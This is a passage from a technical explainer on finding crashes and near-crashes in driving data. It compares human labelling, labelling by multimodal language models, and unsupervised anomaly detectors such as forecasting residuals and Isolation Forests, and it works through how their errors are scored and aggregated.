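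$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clips on which reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two reviewers each called 90% of clips normal at random, they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of clips. To reach the 100-Car reviewers' kappa of 0.65, two reviewers who each call 90% of clips normal would need to agree on nearly 94%. High agreement is therefore less impressive when most clips are normal.

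Reviewers don't always agree with themselves, either. When SHRP 2 reviewers coded the same crash or near-crash again about two months later, they gave the same answers 91% of the time. Agreement was below 80% on what had triggered the event. It was 97% for ordinary driving, although that form had about half as many questions. These reviewers had a detailed manual to follow, unlike the raters in McClafferty and Walker's severity test.

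Fixed rules would make the labels consistent, but the labels would then depend on the chosen threshold. Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, note that researchers have used time-to-collision thresholds from 1.5 to 4 seconds, and that the number of conflicts depends directly on the choice. Changing the threshold for harsh braking also changes which drivers look riskiest. In the European data they analysed, braking counted as harsh above 0.31 g, less than half the main SHRP 2 threshold. They propose thresholds that adapt to the driver and the conditions. This may produce better labels, but someone still has to decide what the thresholds should respond to.

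### The case for labels

Models still need labels, even imperfect ones, to learn which unusual events people consider dangerous, because frequency alone doesn't show this. Researchers also need them to check whether a detector works, and have used labelled SHRP 2 crashes to test a measure of risk.

A master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Deep Learning for Abnormal Driving Behaviour Detection* (Zhang, 2023), seems to show that labels give a large advantage. Zhang compared five models on CitySim, a public dataset of vehicle tracks from drone video. The models classified driving samples as normal or abnormal from the vehicle's position, speed and heading.

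| Model | How Zhang classed it | Accuracy | Accuracy with two-dimensional time-to-collision added |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Supervised | 100% | not compared |
| Random Forest | Supervised | 100% | not compared |
| HELM | Semi-supervised | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| Isolation Forest | Unsupervised | 57.9% | 96.2% |
| Robust Covariance | Unsupervised | 33.4% | 95.7% |

XGBoost and Random Forest combine many decision trees. HELM (hierarchical extreme learning machine) is a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal samples and flags those that don't fit. Isolation Forest rates a sample as unusual if a few random cuts separate it from the rest. Robust Covariance measures how far a sample lies from the centre of most of the data.

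The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels came from thresholds and the supervised models may mainly have learned to reproduce those rules. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe the rules in *Data-driven Semi-supervised Machine Learning with Surrogate Safety Measures*, a paper on the same experiments. They labelled as abnormal roughly the most extreme 16% of accelerations and decelerations at a given speed, sideways acceleration above 1.3 m/s², and lane changes within a metre of another car. Experts then removed labels that looked wrong. The sideways limit is less than a fifth of the one in SHRP 2, so much of this "abnormal" driving was probably harmless.

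The comparison between HELM and the two "unsupervised" models doesn't measure the value of labels either. Zhang and colleagues trained all three only on samples already labelled normal, and they acknowledge that this makes the other two semi-supervised as well. HELM's lead of 37 percentage points over Isolation Forest was therefore a difference between algorithms. The lead shrank to about three points once the researchers added a time-to-collision measure that accounts for sideways movement, so choosing a good input mattered more than choosing the algorithm.

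The test data were also unlike real traffic because most samples were abnormal (11,480, against 3,638 normal ones). A program that flagged every sample would have been right 76% of the time, more often than either "unsupervised" model without the extra input. HELM without that input wrongly flagged 22% of the normal samples, a rate that would overwhelm a reviewer of ordinary driving with false alarms.

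The experiments still support using labels when people know which behaviours they want to find and can describe them, because a supervised model can then find more of the same very accurately. Zhang warns that such a model may fail on kinds of abnormal behaviour that the labels don't cover, and the data contained only three broad kinds.

### Letting a model do the labelling

Since these studies, developers have begun to use models that can interpret video for much of the first search. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo data set of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, chosen for rare and difficult situations. The team selected them using a combination of rules and multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The rules used information that Waymo's software had already extracted from the recordings, such as the positions and predicted movements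 of other road users. The search covered situations such as cyclists losing control, debris on the road and cars cutting in aggressively. The team also used Google's Gemini model to look for scenes with unusual objects.

In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and kept 30% of them, or about 0.03% of the original distance. In the 100-Car study, by contrast, fewer than one clip in a hundred contained a crash or near-crash. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the 30%, because Waymo's categories include situations that may be awkward without being dangerous, such as a detour around roadworks.

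After the search, people still had to watch the whole video for each segment, pick the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible, and write down why. A model then generated up to 64 paths the vehicle could take, and software narrowed them to a dozen or fewer. Human raters chose three and scored each out of ten, deducting two points for a serious fault such as a near miss and one for a lesser fault such as needless braking.

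Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the autonomous vehicle company Motional, gave the model a larger role in *nuReasoning*. After Motional's engineers had filtered the driving logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 30-second clips from the front camera by type and scored their difficulty from 1 for routine driving to 10 for very challenging or rare situations. A clip qualified only if something unusual changed the vehicle's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lanes.

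Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The final data set has 20,000 clips, so if the researchers kept every confirmed clip, the experts checked about 24,500. The experts also chose the moment at which the vehicle had to make a decision. The model then drafted explanations of what the vehicle did and judged whether alternative actions would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Two experts in turn reviewed these drafts. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 84.69% of the model's labels for the vehicle's decisions, but only 76.11% of its labels for the alternatives. Judging how dangerous another action would have been seems difficult for models as well as people.

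This kind of labelling largely overcomes the objection about viewing time. A million hours of video, cut into 30-second clips, would make 120 million clips for a model to score. At an assumed one cent per clip, that would cost $1.2 million, compared with $20 million for human viewers. It also weakens the objection that nobody can list every danger, because a language model can recognise a mattress on the road without a written rule about mattresses.

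However, the confirmation rates of 30% and 82% cover only clips that the automatic search selected, so they don't measure how many critical events it rejected. Experts on nuReasoning didn't check clips that scored below 5, and some of those might contain near misses from the side. The front camera may never show the other vehicle, and if the car doesn't react, the clip also fails the behaviour test. The SHRP 2 triggers could overlook the same kind of near miss.

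To find out how many events the model misses, people would have to watch a random sample of the footage it rejected. At the latest SHRP 2 rate, even 1,150 hours of unfiltered driving would contain only about ten crashes and near-crashes, and the same amount of rejected footage should contain fewer. Checking for missed events therefore requires much of the manual viewing that automatic labelling was meant to avoid.

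Automatic labelling lowers the cost and makes large collections of varied, difficult scenes feasible. But it doesn't settle borderline cases or guarantee that a collection covers every kind of danger. It also needs video of what happened, or at least a picture reconstructed from the data. However, many overhead traffic recordings, including the public NGSIM tracks, come as tables of positions and speeds, which a forecasting model can use directly.

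## Learning normal driving without labels

Forecast errors can indicate danger only if the model has learned how people normally drive. But "normal" has several meanings, and a model learns only one of them from recordings.

### Frequent, lawful and safe

Driving can be normal in the sense of being common, lawful or safe. Often it is all three, as when drivers stop at a red light, but speeding can be common without being lawful. Suppose the limit on a freeway is 100 km/h and nearly everyone drives at 115. The tables don't contain the limit, so a model trained on them will forecast a steady 115 and usually be right. If one driver notices a speed camera and slows to 100, the model's error increases even though the driver is now obeying the limit.

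Tailgating can be common and still dangerous. In the earlier example, a car follows ten metres behind another at 30 m/s. If many drivers in the recordings do this, the model learns to predict it. The prediction is usually right, so the error stays small until the leader brakes, and by then the follower may be unable to stop in time. A simple rule about following distance would have flagged the scene from the start.

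Researchers mean different things by "normal" driving. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, defined 11 types of anomaly as rule-breaking or careless driving, including tailgating and driving the wrong way. Qiu, Misu and Busso (2022), in *Unsupervised Scalable Multimodal Driving Anomaly Detection*, treated normal driving as expected driving. They also sensibly asked people to rate video clips separately for risk and familiarity, since a familiar situation can be risky. A model trained only on recordings learns what is frequent, so someone has to check separately whether the infrequent moments were unlawful or unsafe.

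### Training on everything

The method's first premise is that critical events are so rare that a model trained on all the recordings will learn normal driving anyway. Lyu and colleagues rely on this, because their filters didn't remove hard braking or near-crashes from the Los Angeles recordings.

Many detectors train only on driving known to be normal. Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did this with dashboard video in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*. But someone has to establish that the video contains no anomalies, which is itself a form of labeling. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) describes clean training data as the standard assumption in unsupervised detection. When the data are contaminated with some of the anomalies the detector is supposed to find, many remedies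 require knowing the share of anomalies in advance.

A model can plausibly learn normal driving from unlabelled data even if the data includes a few rare events. Suppose 1,000 scenes look alike for the first few seconds. In 999 of them the car ahead then holds its speed, and in one it brakes and ends up 20 metres short of where it would have been. A model that can't tell the scenes apart and is trained to minimise the average squared error does best by forecasting the average position, which is only two centimetres short. Its error on the braking scene is still 19.98 metres, so leaving that scene in the training data did almost no harm.

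But squaring the errors can also lead the model to memorise a rare dangerous scene. If the model is typically off by one metre in the 999 ordinary scenes, they contribute 999 to the total squared error, while the single braking scene contributes about 400. That one scene then accounts for nearly 30% of the total that training minimises. Because no two real scenes are identical, a large enough network can reduce that error by memorising the exact positions that came before the braking. The dangerous scene would then have a small error, and the search would miss it.

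Experiments outside driving suggest that this risk is real. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, warn that large networks easily memorise anomalies left in their training data. In tests described in *IMPACT* (2026), anomalies made up 2% to 10% of the training data, and detectors that treated all the unlabelled data as normal missed new anomalies that resembled those. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, varied the share of anomalies from 0% to 10% and found that detectors generally got worse as it rose.

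Those shares are far higher than the share of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving. At the 100-Car study's rate of one every 56 hours, about one five-second scene in 40,000 (0.0025%) would contain one. The lowest share in the *IMPACT* tests, 2%, is 800 times as high. Crashes and near-crashes are therefore unlikely to distort what a model learns about driving in general, although it may still memorise individual ones. Risky habits are a bigger problem because they aren't rare. If drivers on a congested freeway brake late and hard every few minutes, the model will learn to forecast this.

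Memorisation is the easier problem to fix. Lyu and colleagues ended training when the error on scenes held back from training stopped falling, which limits how much a network can memorise. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) trained several models on different random subsets of contaminated data and found that the models agreed on common patterns but disagreed on rare anomalies. With driving data, one could similarly train several predictors on different subsets and score each scene only with predictors that hadn't trained on it. This takes more computing but no labels. It doesn't help with risky habits, which would appear in every subset.

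Masakuna and colleagues instead clean the data before the main training. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and record how closely each rebuilt item matches the original during the first rounds of training. For anomalies, this match tends to change in unusual ways from round to round, so a second detector can identify and remove them. Across ten mostly security-related datasets and eight detectors, this cleaning raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 11.2% on average. They assume that anomalies in the training data are harmful noise but acknowledge that some rare cases may carry useful information.

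In driving, many rare cases are harmless. A model trained mostly on freeways has few examples of roundabouts, trams or motorcyclists riding between lanes, so it learns them badly, as it does crashes. Removing these examples from the training data would make its forecasts even worse. If one scene in a thousand contains something harmless but unfamiliar, such scenes will outnumber crashes and near-crashes 40 to 1 at the 100-Car rate. More data should help somewhat, because trams behave much alike and a model can learn them from a moderate number of examples, while near-crashes vary more. Without that data, the premise holds only for common kinds of driving in places that appear often in the training set.

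### Four ways to represent normal driving

Forecasting is one of four main ways to represent normal driving. A network receives the first part of a recorded scene and forecasts the rest. The training program compares the forecast with the recording and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the program stops adjusting the network and uses it to score scenes. The network can't copy the answer because it never receives the part it has to forecast.

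Qiu and colleagues forecast five kinds of data separately: the car's own signals, the driver's physiological signals, and the distances to nearby vehicles, to pedestrians and to cyclists. For each kind, one network generates a forecast while another learns to distinguish forecasts from real recordings. A further network learns to score how much a forecast differs from a recording. It is trained to give a low score when the recording is what really followed and a high score when it is a randomly chosen stretch of driving. A high score for what really followed suggests that something unexpected happened. The researchers' earlier system, like the SHRP 2 triggers, relied on the driver's reactions and could miss a pedestrian whom the driver hadn't noticed, so they added the distances to other road users.

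Forecasting detects unexpected changes better than unusual but steady behaviour. Even if only one driver in ten thousand tailgated, a predictor given two seconds of steady tailgating could easily forecast two more. Ji and colleagues point out a similar problem with low-speed collisions. When two cars drift into each other slowly, each moves smoothly and a model can forecast both paths well. They therefore combined trajectory forecasts with a model of how pairs of road users normally move relative to each other and a model that reconstructs and forecasts the whole camera image.

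Reconstruction, the second approach, uses an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, might compress a scene's 1,050 numbers to 20, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild all 1,050 from those 20. If $x$ is the scene and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version, the error is

$$e = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

Twenty numbers can describe a scene well only if it follows regular patterns, such as cars staying in their lanes and neighbouring cars moving at similar speeds. A car that swerves across two lanes breaks these patterns, so the autoencoder should rebuild the scene poorly. Unlike a predictor, though, the autoencoder receives the whole scene, including the swerve. If the bottleneck is too wide, the network can copy almost anything and the error does little to distinguish unusual scenes from ordinary ones, but if it is too narrow, the network rebuilds even ordinary scenes badly. One of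 the autoencoders that Wiederer and colleagues tested did worse than a much simpler method that assumes constant speed.

The third approach asks how many training examples resemble a new one. Wiederer and colleagues used an encoder to summarise each vehicle's movement in a few numbers, then estimated how densely the training examples were packed around that summary. For a single number $z$, with training examples $z_1$ to $z_n$, the estimate is

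$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{z - z_i}{h}\right)$$

The function $K$ places a bell-shaped bump on each training example, and the formula adds the bumps together. Where few bumps overlap, the density is low and the movement counts as abnormal. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. If they are very narrow, almost every new scene looks abnormal, and if they are very wide, crashes are hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. A one-class support vector machine doesn't estimate the density. It learns a boundary around most of the training examples, and anything outside counts as abnormal. Either method could flag steady tailgating if it were rare and the summary included the gap between the cars.

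Wiederer and colleagues tested these methods on data from a driving simulator, because real recordings contain few anomalies and staging them would endanger people. Human players drove two cars along a two-lane highway and produced 113 normal and 33 abnormal sequences. The researchers trained the models on 80 of the normal sequences and tested them on the rest of the data. Since the training data contained no anomalies, the results show little about how the methods would cope if it did.

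### Isolating points by random cuts

The fourth approach, the Isolation Forest, doesn't build a model of normal driving at all. It makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate each point from the others. Points that are few and different should need fewer cuts. To build one tree, the algorithm:

1. draws a random sample of the data, often 256 points;
2. picks one feature at random, such as speed, and a random cut between its lowest and highest values in the sample;
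3. splits the points into those below the cut and those above it;
4. repeats the last two steps within each group until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

The path length $h(x)$ is the number of cuts it takes to isolate point $x$. After building, say, 100 trees, the algorithm averages the path lengths and converts the average into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(m)}, \qquad c(m) = 2H_{m-1} - \frac{2(m-1)}{m}$$

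Here $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length, $m$ is the number of points in each tree's sample, and $H_{m-1}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(m-1)$. The term $c(m)$ adjusts for sample size. It is a typical path length for a random tree with $m$ points, about 10.2 when $m$ is 256. A point whose average path length equals $c(m)$ scores 0.5. Scores near 1 suggest an anomaly, and scores well below 0.5 suggest an ordinary point (*A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors*, 2022).

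With only one feature, there is no need to build the trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average for trees that use all the data and have no depth limit. If $n$ different values stand in ascending order, there are $n-1$ gaps between neighbours, and the expected path length of a value $x$ is

$$E[h(x)] = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{w_k}{D_k(x)}$$

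Here $w_k$ is the width of gap $k$, and $D_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the far end of that gap. In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) liken each fraction to how large the gap would look to someone standing at $x$.

Suppose the hardest braking in five scenes is 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 8 m/s². The gap between 2.5 and 8 covers 5.5 of the 7 units in the whole range, so the first cut has a 79% chance of isolating the hard braking. Its expected path length is

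$$\frac{0.5}{7} + \frac{0.5}{6.5} + \frac{0.5}{6} + \frac{5.5}{5.5} \approx 1.23$$

| Hardest braking (m/s²) | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.62 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 3.35 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 3.42 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 8.0 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

The scene with the gentlest braking gets the second-highest score because it lies at the edge of the data. The algorithm has no information that gentle braking is safer than hard braking.

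The user turns scores into decisions by choosing a contamination setting, the share of the data to flag. A setting of 10% flags the highest-scoring tenth of the scenes, whether or not a tenth of them are unusual. Despite its name, the setting doesn't measure how contaminated the training data are.

Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that the method effectively detects geometrically isolated points. However, Zheng and colleagues showed that it is less sensitive to anomalies between two groups than to those at the edge. With one feature, a single cut can isolate an extreme value, but a point in the middle needs at least two. A car doing 60 km/h between a jam at 20 and a free-flowing lane at 100 may therefore be harder to find than one doing 160. Szalai and Horváth describe another problem, called masking, in which many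 similar anomalies form a tight cluster that looks like normal data. A hundred near-crashes at the same badly designed junction might be missed for this reason. Building each tree from a small sample helps because each tree then contains only a few of the similar anomalies.

Unusual combinations of features are even harder to isolate. Slow cars usually keep small gaps and fast cars large ones, so a fast car with a small gap is unusual even though its speed and gap are each ordinary. Each cut uses only one feature, so isolating this car may take about as many cuts as isolating a normal one.

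Xu and colleagues designed the Deep Isolation Forest to find such combinations. It passes the data through untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network combines the original features into new ones, and the algorithm makes its random cuts on those. A new feature that rises with speed and falls with the gap would put the fast tailgater at one end of its range, where a single cut could isolate it. Any one random feature may be useless, so the method uses many networks and averages the results.

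### A search without a learned predictor

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied the Deep Isolation Forest to real driving. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, used 100 hours of recordings from test drives on public roads in Europe. They cut them into six-second windows, with a new window starting every three seconds. No predictor forecast what would happen in a window. Instead, they summarised each one with a few features:

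- how much the speed varied, as a share of the highest speed in the window;
- whether rain, sun glare or camera blur was severe;
- whether the road was dry, wet or snow-covered;
- how well the car kept to its lane;
- a collision risk, which rises as the time-to-collision falls and as the other vehicle gets closer to being straight ahead.

The detector used 50 random networks with six trees each, and the researchers compared it with an ordinary Isolation Forest that also had 300 trees in total. The recordings had no labels, so the researchers wrote rules to select windows that should count as anomalies. The rules covered extreme changes in speed, high collision risk and poor lane keeping in severe rain, as well as odd combinations such as severe rain on a dry road. They selected 550 windows, and the researchers counted how many of these were among the 100 highest-scoring windows.

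| How the 100 windows were chosen | Matched the rules | Share of the 550 found |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Isolation Forest | 84 | 15% |
| Isolation Forest | 65 | 12% |
| At random | 12 | 2% |

The 84% is the precision, the share of flagged windows that matched the rule-defined anomalies, although Le and colleagues describe it as the share of anomalies detected. The recall, the share of all 550 anomalies that the detector found, was only 15%. With 100 windows flagged, even a perfect detector would have reached just 18%. The 12 matches among the random windows are also puzzling. The researchers say the 550 windows were about 2% of the data, so a random hundred should contain about two. The chance of getting 12 or more is roughly one in a million, so the random windows may have come from a different pool or the 2% may be wrong. The Deep Isolation Forest still did clearly better than chance and found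 more matches than the ordinary version.

A bigger problem is that the rules used the same features as the detector. They flagged extreme values and unusual combinations, which the Deep Isolation Forest is also good at isolating, so much of the agreement may mean only that both methods found the same outliers in the same table. Both will miss anything the table leaves out, such as a cyclist approaching from the side. The supervised models' perfect scores have a similar problem, because the CitySim data was labeled using thresholds.

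Some of the rules don't describe danger either. Severe rain on a dry road probably means a sensor is wrong, which is useful for engineers to know but isn't a near-crash. The speed feature can also score high without any danger. Le and colleagues chose it so that slowing from 30 to 10 km/h would score higher than slowing from 200 to 180, but it gives the maximum value of 1 to any window in which the car stops completely, including a gentle stop from 50 km/h at a traffic light.

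The researchers also inspected video frames from the highest-scoring windows. Their examples include high speed on a slippery road near an unsafe lane boundary, and sudden braking after the car in front changed lanes without signalling. These examples show that the detector can find hazards, but not how many of the 100 windows were hazardous. At the 100-Car rate, 100 hours of driving would contain only about two crashes or near-crashes, so most of the 84 matches were probably neither.

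Choosing features by hand brings human judgement back into a method meant to work without labels. A predictor depends less on such choices because it can work directly with positions and speeds. But it produces a separate error for every vehicle at every moment, and someone still has to decide how to combine these errors into one score.

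## Turning prediction errors into a score for each scene

A predictor that forecasts seven vehicles at 25 moments produces 175 errors for each scene, but a reviewer needs a list of scenes with the most suspicious at the top. Lyu and colleagues turn each error into a number, combine the numbers into a scene score, and choose a cut-off. The order of the list depends heavily on how they combine the numbers, and some common methods rank hard braking below uneventful traffic.

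### The residual

Lyu and colleagues split each five-second scene in half. Their predictor is a Transformer, a neural network that weighs each part of its input against the other parts. It receives the first 25 time steps, a tenth of a second apart, and forecasts the other 25. For each vehicle $a$ at each future time $t$, it forecasts a position $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ and a speed $\hat{v}$, which the researchers compare with the recorded values:

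$$e^{\text{pos}}_{a,t} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{p}}_{a,t} - \mathbf{p}_{a,t} \rVert \qquad\qquad e^{\text{vel}}_{a,t} = \lvert \hat{v}_{a,t} - v_{a,t} \rvert$$

The first error is the straight-line distance between the two positions, and the second is the difference in speed. The residual is a weighted sum:

$$e_{a,t} = 1.0 \, e^{\text{pos}}_{a,t} + 0.5 \, e^{\text{vel}}_{a,t}$$

If a car is 2 metres from its forecast position and 3 m/s slower than forecast, its residual is $2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$.

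The weight of 0.5 means that a speed error of 1 m/s counts as much as a position error of half a metre. Lyu and colleagues used the same weights when training the predictor and don't report trying others. They rescaled positions and speeds to a common spread before training, and don't say whether they converted the errors back to metres and metres per second before adding them. If they didn't, a speed error of 1 m/s is equivalent to a different position error.

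Including speed makes the residual rise sooner. Suppose the predictor expects a car to hold its speed, but the car brakes at 4 m/s², and speed errors have a weight of 0.5. After half a second the car is 0.5 metres short of its forecast position and 2 m/s too slow, so speed contributes 1.0 of the total residual of 1.5. After 2.5 seconds it is 12.5 metres short and 10 m/s too slow, so speed contributes 5 of 17.5.

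The formula ignores the direction of the error. A car 2 metres further along its lane than forecast gets the same position error as one 2 metres to the side, which may be halfway into the next lane. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the rules of a forecasting competition, allows a forecast of where a fast-moving vehicle will be in three seconds to be wrong by 2 metres along the direction of travel but only 1 metre sideways.

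### Combining 175 residuals

Lyu and colleagues compare four aggregators: the maximum, the 95th percentile, the mean, and the mean of the $k$ largest residuals. Three invented scenes, each with 175 residuals, show how much the choice matters:

- In scene A, every residual is 1.0. The predictor is slightly wrong about everyone, perhaps because the whole queue is moving a little more slowly than forecast.
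- In scene B, one car brakes hard. Five residuals are 6.0 and the other 170 are 0.5.
- In scene C, the tracking software misplaces one car in one frame. One residual is 8.0 and the other 174 are 0.5.

| Aggregator | Scene A | Scene B | Scene C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.54 | A |
| 95th percentile | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | C |
| Mean of the five largest | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | B |

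The mean for scene B is $(5 \times 6.0 + 170 \times 0.5)/175 = 0.66$. The hard braking has little effect on the mean because the other 170 residuals are small. It has no effect on the 95th percentile, which does not depend on how large the eight largest of the 175 residuals are. A single vehicle would have to depart from its forecast for nine time steps, almost a second, to raise the 95th percentile.

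Taking the maximum keeps a short event from being diluted, but one bad measurement can send a harmless scene to the top of the ranking. Lyu and colleagues' filter removes only jumps of more than 10 metres between frames, so an 8-metre glitch would pass. They still chose the maximum after comparing all four aggregators on the Los Angeles recordings.

The mean of the five largest residuals works best here, partly because scene B has exactly five large ones. But scene B ranks first when averaging the $k$ largest for any $k$ from 2 to 54. The main weakness is the assumption that a glitch lasts only one frame. If the software confuses two cars for half a second, the residuals look like those of scene B. A glitch in the last frame before the forecast begins gives the predictor a false starting position, which may make all 25 residuals for that vehicle large.

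The number of vehicles also affects the score. If the braking car in scene B were the only vehicle recorded, the mean would be 1.6 instead of 0.66, and the scene would rank above A. The maximum tends to rise with the number of vehicles, because each one is another chance of a large residual. If 1% of vehicle tracks contain a glitch, so will about 2% of scenes with two vehicles and nearly 7% of scenes with seven.

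Another option is to score only the prediction error at the final time step. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) considers this for other kinds of recordings, alongside averaging over every time step or every few steps. Scoring only the final step saves computation but suits driving badly, because a car that swerves around an obstacle and returns to its lane may finish close to its forecast position and so get a low score.

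### Why raw residuals aren't comparable

All four aggregators treat a residual of 2.0 as equally surprising wherever it occurs, even though forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. *SANDO* (2026), which presents a method for steering robots around moving obstacles, explains that an error $\delta v$ in estimated speed produces a position error of $\delta v \, t$ after $t$ seconds, while an error $\delta a$ in estimated acceleration produces one of $\frac{1}{2}\delta a \, t^2$.

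*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) measured this growth on the same stretch of Los Angeles freeway that Lyu and colleagues used. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in metres for a constant-velocity forecast and for the best of the ten methods compared.

| Forecast | 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.31 | 2.56 | 3.89 | 5.12 |
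| Best model | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.49 |

For the best model, an error of 1.5 metres is ordinary four seconds into the forecast but more than five times the typical error at one second. The largest raw error in a scene therefore usually comes from the end of the forecast, even if the most unusual error came earlier.

Errors also grow with speed. If the forecast speed is 5% too high, a car travelling at 30 m/s will be almost 4 metres short of its forecast position after 2.5 seconds, but a car travelling at 5 m/s will be only about 0.6 metres short. So fast traffic would rank highest even if everyone drove equally predictably.

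The manoeuvre probably affects the error as well. *X-TRACK* (2025) tested 11 models on a selection of NGSIM traffic with equal numbers of lane-changing and lane-keeping examples, and even the best was off by 4.00 metres at four seconds, far more than the 1.49 metres above. The models had only 1,634 training examples, which explains some of the gap, but lane changes are also harder to forecast, even though most are harmless.

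Finally, some of the error comes from the recording. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) shows a car in the Los Angeles data apparently switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second, which no driver does. This noise is uneven. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) explains that the NGSIM software treats everything in the camera image as lying flat on the road, so it can badly misplace tall vehicles like lorries and buses. It also reports tracking problems at almost every wave of braking in the recordings it checked. A bus creeping through a traffic jam could therefore get a large residual without doing anything unusual.

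All 11 models in the *X-TRACK* comparison did worse on NGSIM than on highD, a set of cleaner drone recordings from German highways. After five seconds, X-TRACK's own forecasts were off by 5.17 metres on NGSIM and 1.76 metres on highD. The researchers attribute the gap to NGSIM's smaller training set and its tracking errors. X-TRACK, which can forecast only physically possible movements, also did slightly worse on NGSIM than a version without that restriction. The researchers think the unrestricted version learned to imitate the tracking errors. A predictor limited to physically possible movements may therefore send more tracking errors to the reviewers.

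### Scaling and smoothing

The usual remedy is to compare each error with others of the same kind. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) does this for networks of sensors:

$$a_i = \frac{e_i - \text{median}_i}{\text{IQR}_i}$$

The interquartile range (IQR) is the spread of the middle half of the errors. The method then takes the maximum over all sensors, because a fault may affect only one of them.

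In traffic, one could group the errors by how far ahead the forecast reaches. Suppose the median error is 0.2 metres with an IQR of 0.1 at one second, and 0.8 metres with an IQR of 0.4 at 2.5 seconds. An error of 1 metre then scores 8 at one second but only 0.5 at 2.5 seconds. One could split the groups further by speed and vehicle type.

The median and IQR work better here than the mean and standard deviation because a few extreme errors hardly change them. Take the errors 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The last is 45 IQRs above the median but only two standard deviations above the mean, because it inflates both.

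The method assumes that most errors in each group are ordinary. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), which monitors industrial processes, calculates the median and IQR from data that contain only normal operation. Unlabelled traffic data can't be guaranteed to contain only normal driving. A few near-crashes would barely change the median and IQR, but scaling can make common risky habits look ordinary, just as training can. The median and IQR are also unreliable in small groups, and if the errors in a group are nearly identical, the IQR is so small that a trivial deviation gets an enormous score.

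A fixed rule, such as dividing each error by the tolerance in Waymo's competition rules, requires no estimates from the data. Waymo designed this tolerance for judging forecasts rather than finding danger. Along the direction of travel, it grows from 2 metres for forecasts three seconds ahead to 3.6 at five seconds and 6 at eight. It is half as large for vehicles that start below 1.4 m/s and rises steadily with starting speed to its full value at 11 m/s. Dividing by the tolerance assumes that errors grow in the same way for every predictor and every road. The tolerance is also the same at all starting speeds above 11 m/s (about 40 km/h), so it doesn't correct for speed differences in free-flowing freeway traffic.

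Another approach converts each error into a measure of how improbable it is, given past errors. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) fits a bell curve to the errors from each sensor and computes

$$-\log(1 - F(e))$$

where $F(e)$ is the share of errors that the curve places below $e$. Errors one, two and three standard deviations above the mean score about 1.8, 3.8 and 6.6. Adding the scores assumes that the errors are independent, but if a car brakes unexpectedly, it will be behind its forecast position at every later step, so five large residuals in a row may all reflect one surprise. A bell curve also fits badly if extreme errors are common. One system described in the survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) discards the highest and lowest 3% of errors before fitting the curve, which assumes that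 these extremes would distort the picture of normal behaviour.

Another version recalculates the average and spread over a moving window. In traffic, this could correct for changes such as the start of rain, but it would also hide a gradual increase in risky driving.

Smoothing can remove a one-frame glitch, which none of this scaling does. Averaging each residual with the ones just before and after it for the same car lowers the peak in scene C from 8.0 to 3.0. The peak in scene B stays at 6.0 if its five large residuals are consecutive and belong to one car, so scoring by the maximum then ranks B first. Smoothing assumes that real events last longer than measurement errors, which is often but not always true.

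Smoothing the tracks before training the predictor is also common and carries a similar risk, since it can flatten brief but real sudden braking. The sensor-network method smooths its scores because abrupt changes often produce large errors even when the behaviour is normal, but in driving an abrupt change may be the event being searched for.

### The cut-off

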